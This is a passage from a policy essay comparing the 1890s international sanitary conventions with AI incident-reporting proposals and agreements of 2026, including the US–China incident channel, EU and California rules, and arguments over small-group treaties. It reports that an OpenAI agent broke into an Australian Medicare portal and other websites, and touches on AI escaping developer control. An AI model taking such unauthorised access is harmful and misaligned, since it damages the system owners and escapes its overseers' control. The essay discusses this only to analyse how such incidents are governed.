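The criteria worked well for sudden, serious events with a clear cause, but less well for harm that builds up among millions of users. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule triggered by single events would apply either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring for abnormal changes in the rate instead, as banks do for fraud losses. The sanitary conventions similarly had detailed rules for cholera's arrival in a European port but almost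 none for its permanent presence in Bengal.

A second proposal, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for permanent institutions centred on the United Nations and open to all states. They would be modelled partly on the health regulations and partly on the world's nuclear, climate and trade bodies. The emergency mechanism would resemble the committee of experts that advises the WHO's director-general, and money would come through the UN and the World Bank.

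Membership would therefore be as wide as possible, but a narrower group drafted the plan. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the drafting. The contributors came mostly from Chinese institutions, including Alibaba, Tencent and ZTE, with a few from countries such as Brazil and Sri Lanka. None of the leading American AI companies is listed as a contributor. Whatever the plan's merits, an American government would probably treat it much as Britain treated French drafts in the 1850s.

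Other writers focus on declaring an emergency. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* cites the WHO's power to declare one, and argues that governments already have the legal tools and mainly need to agree on how to use them. Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* proposes letting a coordinator act when AI is only a suspected cause, because proof could take too long. The NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises an article by Jon Truby, who calls for a UN-backed plan with shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication.

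All these plans have to deal with how other governments respond to a warning. The WHO has often advised against travel bans when declaring an emergency, and many governments have imposed them anyway. If an international body named one company's system as a danger, other countries might block everything from that company or its home country. The Dresden convention of 1893 required governments to report outbreaks and limited how others could respond. The AI proposals emphasise reporting more than limits on the response, although fear of the response is a large part of why governments don't report.

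### AI agreements at the end of 2026

The United States and China have gone furthest towards a notification system. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September 2026 that they had just held their first AI dialogue, though their officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. Over the next two days both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and another round of talks in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. But the summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

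The US and China were still setting up a direct channel on AI in November. Report.az's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) covers a speech by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that each side would quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own systems. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who said the channel's value depended on what counts as an incident and who is at each end. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

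Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese account does not mention the incident channel. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when negotiations would take place. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

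On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court. It is further in form from a sanitary convention than anything else discussed here, because the parties are businesses and the only government involved is their own.

Some binding rules on incidents exist, but they are regional. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and a code of practice fills in the details for the most capable systems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists deadlines under the code of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California's law, SB 53, has its own list of reportable events.

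In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts on AI and an annual dialogue open to all governments. It appointed the experts in February 2026, although the United States voted against. The panel assesses evidence but cannot tell a government or a company what to do, so it is more like the scientific commission that delegates proposed at Vienna in 1874 than the WHO.

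Most poorer countries have had little part in the smaller groups. The UN's advisory body on AI examined seven non-UN initiatives in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Okolo and Raji (2026) describe some of the reasons in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, using "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been pushed to the economic margins. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, while the United States has almost half of the world's data centres.

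The count of 118 is direct evidence of who belongs to the agreements, though joining some of them would have given a country little influence. Figures on internet access and data centres show who can build AI, which affects who is invited but does not determine who should be. The exclusion is also not complete, since by July 2025 about thirteen African countries had national AI strategies or draft policies, and the African Union had adopted a strategy for the continent.

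### Six points of comparison

The table compares the sanitary conventions with the AI agreements and rules in place or under construction in late 2026.

| | Sanitary conventions, 1892–1912 | AI rules, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Mostly European governments, some of them also speaking for colonies | Two governments for the incident channel; the EU and California for their own laws |
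| Where the controls are | Chiefly Suez, the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf | AI companies, the European market, and foreign data centres that use American chips |
| Who pays | Host governments, shipowners and pilgrims | Companies for testing and reports; everyone else for their own defences |
| Who is told, and when | Other governments, from 1903 at the first confirmed case | Washington or Beijing, with no announced deadline; EU officials within days |
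| Whose traffic is exempt | Warships, and often first-class passengers in practice | Military systems under many rules; American companies under a chip rule |
| Is the source controlled? | Hardly at all in Indian towns | Partly, by regional law and voluntary promises |

The incident channel has fewer members than any of the sanitary conferences. Twelve states attended the first one, and the Ottoman Empire, which had the most to lose, could at least object. Other governments have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. This would matter more if the two went beyond promising to warn each other and their "joint guardrails" became conditions that other countries had to meet.

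The AI controls that most resemble the Red Sea stations are those on computer chips. On 16 November the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. An American company could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company could not.

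Like the lighter treatment of mail ships, the exemption has a reason. American courts and regulators can more easily enforce rules against an American company, so the government may trust it to keep Chinese customers out. But the five countries did not write the rule, and their businesses bear the delay. The parallel is also limited because the rule is mainly about rivalry with China, while quarantine at Kamaran, whatever else it did, was meant to stop a disease.

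Governments do not want foreigners inspecting their armed forces. That is why they kept health officers off their warships, and they leave military AI out of many AI rules for much the same reason. But the danger of an AI system does not depend on who owns it, just as the danger of cholera did not depend on who owned the ship. An unwritten understanding about human control of military decisions is better than none, but outsiders cannot check whether governments follow it.

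Most proposals also leave each country to pay for its own defence. If an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision) looks for weaknesses in government websites, every government has to find and repair its own. A country with few computer specialists is in a similar position to Persia in the 1890s, which had a health council but hardly any port doctors. Governments have begun to address this problem in the health regulations, adding equity principles and a financing mechanism in 2024 (Phelan and Gostin, 2025). An AI treaty copied from the 2005 version would impose duties on countries without these provisions to help them.

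### The Medicare portal and the duty to report

In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. According to accounts of the case, the access happened in June, OpenAI discovered it in August, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September. If those dates are right, Australia learned of the access 72 to 101 days after it happened and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did.

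Health law offers a way to judge that delay. The 2005 regulations require a report if the answer to at least two of four screening questions is yes, and this incident would have met that test. An AI agent breaking into a government system was certainly unusual, and this one had already crossed a border. The regulations allow three days, so a company that learned of the break-in on 31 August would have had to report it by 3 September, a week before OpenAI did. If the company learned of it on 1 August, the deadline would have been 4 August.

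The AI rules now in force or under construction would have done less for Australia:

| Rule | Does it cover the case? | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of the 2005 health regulations, applied to AI | Yes, on the two answers above | Three days | An international body, which informs other governments |
| EU code of practice | Perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days | The EU's AI Office |
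| California's SB 53 | Probably not, unless someone was injured or the system deceived its developer | Fifteen days | A state emergency office |
| US–China channel | Unclear without a definition of "incident" | "Quickly", in Bessent's description | The other government |

None of the three AI rules requires anyone to tell the country whose system the agent entered. If the channel had been working and the event had counted as serious, the United States might have had to warn China about an intrusion in Australia before anyone warned Australia. Australia is a rich ally with close intelligence ties to the United States, and a country without those ties could expect to wait at least as long.

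California's rule illustrates a weakness that Gomez and colleagues found in American and European law. Most triggers require harm that somebody can confirm, but the developer may see only its own side of an event. OpenAI could read its agent's records without knowing what anyone later did with the information. Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, an agent that had escaped its developer's control would trigger the alarm immediately. If investigators decided that OpenAI had kept control, the case might justify only sharing information.

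The health regulations do not fit the case perfectly either. They bind governments, and in an outbreak the government usually learns of the first patients from its own doctors. Here the information was held by OpenAI, a private company. If the reporting deadline ran only from when the American government found out, the rule would not cover the earlier weeks when OpenAI already knew. An AI agreement would need to count the deadline from when the company finds out, so each government would have to pass a law requiring its companies to report.

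OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of the delay. Engineers have to work out what happened, and publishing a weakness before anyone has repaired it can help other attackers. Hamburg's officials had no such excuse for keeping quiet about cholera, because their silence protected nobody from it. But OpenAI's reasons are for not telling the public too soon, and they don't justify keeping the information from the Australian officials who could have repaired the portal.

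Companies also have a more familiar, commercial reason to stay silent. A company that reports an incident can expect investigations, lost customers and pressure to stop work, while a competitor with the same problem carries on. South Africa was in a similar position when it faced flight bans within days of reporting Omicron. Under the EU's code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to reduce the penalty for reporting. In a modern version of the Dresden bargain, governments could go further by agreeing to restrict only the system involved, instead of all the company's products, and to lift the restriction once outside experts had confirmed the repair.

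Such a bargain would also need someone to catch companies that didn't report incidents. If the WHO reads about an outbreak in a newspaper, it can ask the government concerned about it. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body has this power over AI incidents. Such a power might do more than a deadline to make early reporting worthwhile.

### Britain's part in the comparison

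The comparison seems to fail because the source of the danger is different. European delegates believed that cholera came from India and tried to stop it before it reached Europe. The most capable AI systems come mainly from the United States and China, the countries now negotiating the rules, so those two governments cannot protect themselves by setting up controls in third countries.

Britain is therefore a better parallel for the United States than Europe as a whole. It governed the territory that other states considered the source of cholera, had the largest commercial interest in free movement from there, and resisted obligations that would have applied there. When Monod attacked its record on cholera in 1894, Britain defended itself and accepted no obligation to clean any Indian town. Trump has similarly said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according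 to VOA. Both governments could also argue that those in danger should protect themselves, with better drains in Britain's case and better computer security in America's.

That argument has some merit, as it did in the 1890s. Altona's filters protected it whatever Hamburg or India did, and a well-secured portal is safer from every intruder, human or not. But one badly supervised agent can try thousands of portals, so a single repair at the company may prevent more harm than thousands of repairs elsewhere. In the Medicare case, control at the source would have meant limiting the agent's internet access and monitoring what it did, while control at the border would have meant Australia fixing the weakness first.

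The differences from Britain's case mostly make control at the source easier for AI. To reduce cholera in India, the government would have had to provide clean water for hundreds of millions of people. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and they already test their systems before release. These companies choose to train and sell their systems and can choose to delay them, whereas nobody invented cholera or sold it for profit. The people at the source also have more political power. Indians could not vote out the government that neglected their water, but Americans can vote, and an AI accident may well harm them first.

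Duties at the source are harder to agree on for AI because it has two leading producers that distrust each other, whereas India had only one government. Each producer can say that a duty at home would let the other get ahead. Britain never had this excuse because countries were not competing over cholera. This is a good reason for the two to accept the same duties at the same time. Bessent said they would exchange methods for testing systems before release, which at least addresses the source but does not oblige either to use the methods.

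Control at the source is also possible only until a company publishes a system's weights. After that, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the company cannot recall it. Rules for developers would therefore have to apply before publication, and other countries would still need defences against the copies. In this respect, a released AI system somewhat resembles cholera after it reached Europe.

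The other governments eventually won a concession from Britain by offering one. The Venice convention of 1892 gave British ships quick passage through the canal in return for an inspection at Suez, and Britain ratified it after initially holding back. A large market can make a similar offer over AI. Companies that want European customers have to meet European rules wherever they build their systems, so the EU can exert some control at the source from its own border. Mediterranean ports could in theory have refused ships from any Indian city without clean water, but they needed the trade too much to try. A small country that wants access to AI is in a similar position today.

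### Starting with a small group

The usual argument for beginning with a few capable states is that they can agree faster. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a tariff cut of 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. The later talks covered much more than tariffs, so the number of parties explains only part of the difference. Cihon and colleagues also argue that talks about a new technology go slowly when a few states have far more at stake, or know far more, than the others, and both conditions apply to AI.

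They say an agreement can seldom combine many members with strict duties, so negotiators usually have to choose between them. Their example of a weak compromise is the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which negotiators diluted so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. One solution they consider is to split the subject into several narrow treaties and let the powerful states ratify those they can accept.

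Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends starting with allies. It suggests teams for AI crises similar to the rapid-response teams the WHO uses to bring experts together during outbreaks. Countries that already share intelligence could form them first, because their experts trust one another and most of the relevant specialists work there. It considers forums open to all states useful for agreeing on common terms but too slow for an emergency. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes a broader group that includes scientists, charities and companies as well as governments, and calls for an eventual agency to ensure that expertise is not confined to rich countries. An article on an MIT website proposes starting with talks between Washington and Beijing and later bringing in the G20 or the whole UN.

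The conferences began to succeed when they took on narrower subjects, without involving fewer countries. Twelve states attended the failed conference of 1851, and the convention of 1892 had fourteen parties. Supporters of an AI agreement among a small group of countries should therefore consider whether they need fewer countries or only a shorter agenda.

States outside the group object that they would have to live under rules they had no part in making. Okolo and Raji argue that European and other Western frameworks are already spreading to countries whose laws, economies and regulators are very different. Third World Network's *The Road to IHR Reform* collects the same kind of complaint from health negotiations, including objections that an American plan for the health regulations would put heavy obligations on developing countries and that emergency preparedness schemes served the interests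 of rich ones.

The founders of a small group also decide what counts as a danger. The African Union's AI strategy lists the loss of local knowledge and harm to the environment, including electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies. American and Chinese officials discussing incidents are more likely to think of attacks on power stations and military systems. At the 1926 conference the Swiss delegate wanted to leave smallpox out because it existed everywhere, and an AI agreement could just as easily omit a slow or widespread harm. Changing the list becomes expensive once companies and officials have built their reporting systems around it.

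Supporters can reasonably reply that if the two leading producers made their systems safer, people everywhere would benefit, including those whose governments had no seat in the negotiations. Waiting for 190 governments to agree could leave the same people exposed to the risks for years. Similarly, many pilgrims would have welcomed a treaty in which a few European powers agreed only to clean Calcutta's water supply.

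Whether a small group is fair depends largely on whom its members bind. At Dresden in 1893, European governments mostly limited what they could do to one another. At Paris a year later, they set rules for pilgrims and for stations on Ottoman territory, and the Ottoman Empire did not sign. The US–China channel looks more like Dresden so far, since each side has promised to report on its own systems, while the chip licences look more like Paris. Outsiders have much less reason to object when two governments accept duties themselves than when they write duties for Malaysia or Brazil.

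An agreement that starts small could also reduce the objection by requiring members to warn any country whose systems an agent enters, member or not. This would have helped Australia with almost no burden on members. Members could also publish the terms and set a date for opening the agreement to other countries. The two governments have announced nothing of this kind, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

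### What the widening of 1926 shows

People who favour starting with a small group of states can point to the sanitary conferences, which grew from twelve participating states in 1851 to more than fifty in 1926, as evidence that such a group can expand.

The timing is less encouraging, because the widening came seventy-five years after the first conference, and AI may change more in five years than steamships did in fifty. Wider membership also did not bring equal power. The pilgrimage kept its separate rules, and foreign governments gave up their votes on Egypt's quarantine board in 1938 because Egypt was becoming more independent, not because the conference had grown.

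The 1926 conference also doesn't show that it was necessary to start with a small group. Nobody knows whether a wider conference in 1866, with Indian or Arab delegates who could speak for themselves, would have achieved less. The delegates might have argued for longer, or paid attention to Mecca's water thirty years before anyone did.

The American republics gained more from the old system than most latecomers by building an alternative. They had their own bureau and sanitary code, so the planners in Paris had to fit the new convention around both. Persia had no such organisation and continued to receive rules for the Gulf. For AI, regional bodies such as the African Union and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, could play a similar role if they collected their own incident reports and bargained together for access to tests and warnings. The African Union's AI strategy is a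 beginning, but members do not have to follow it.
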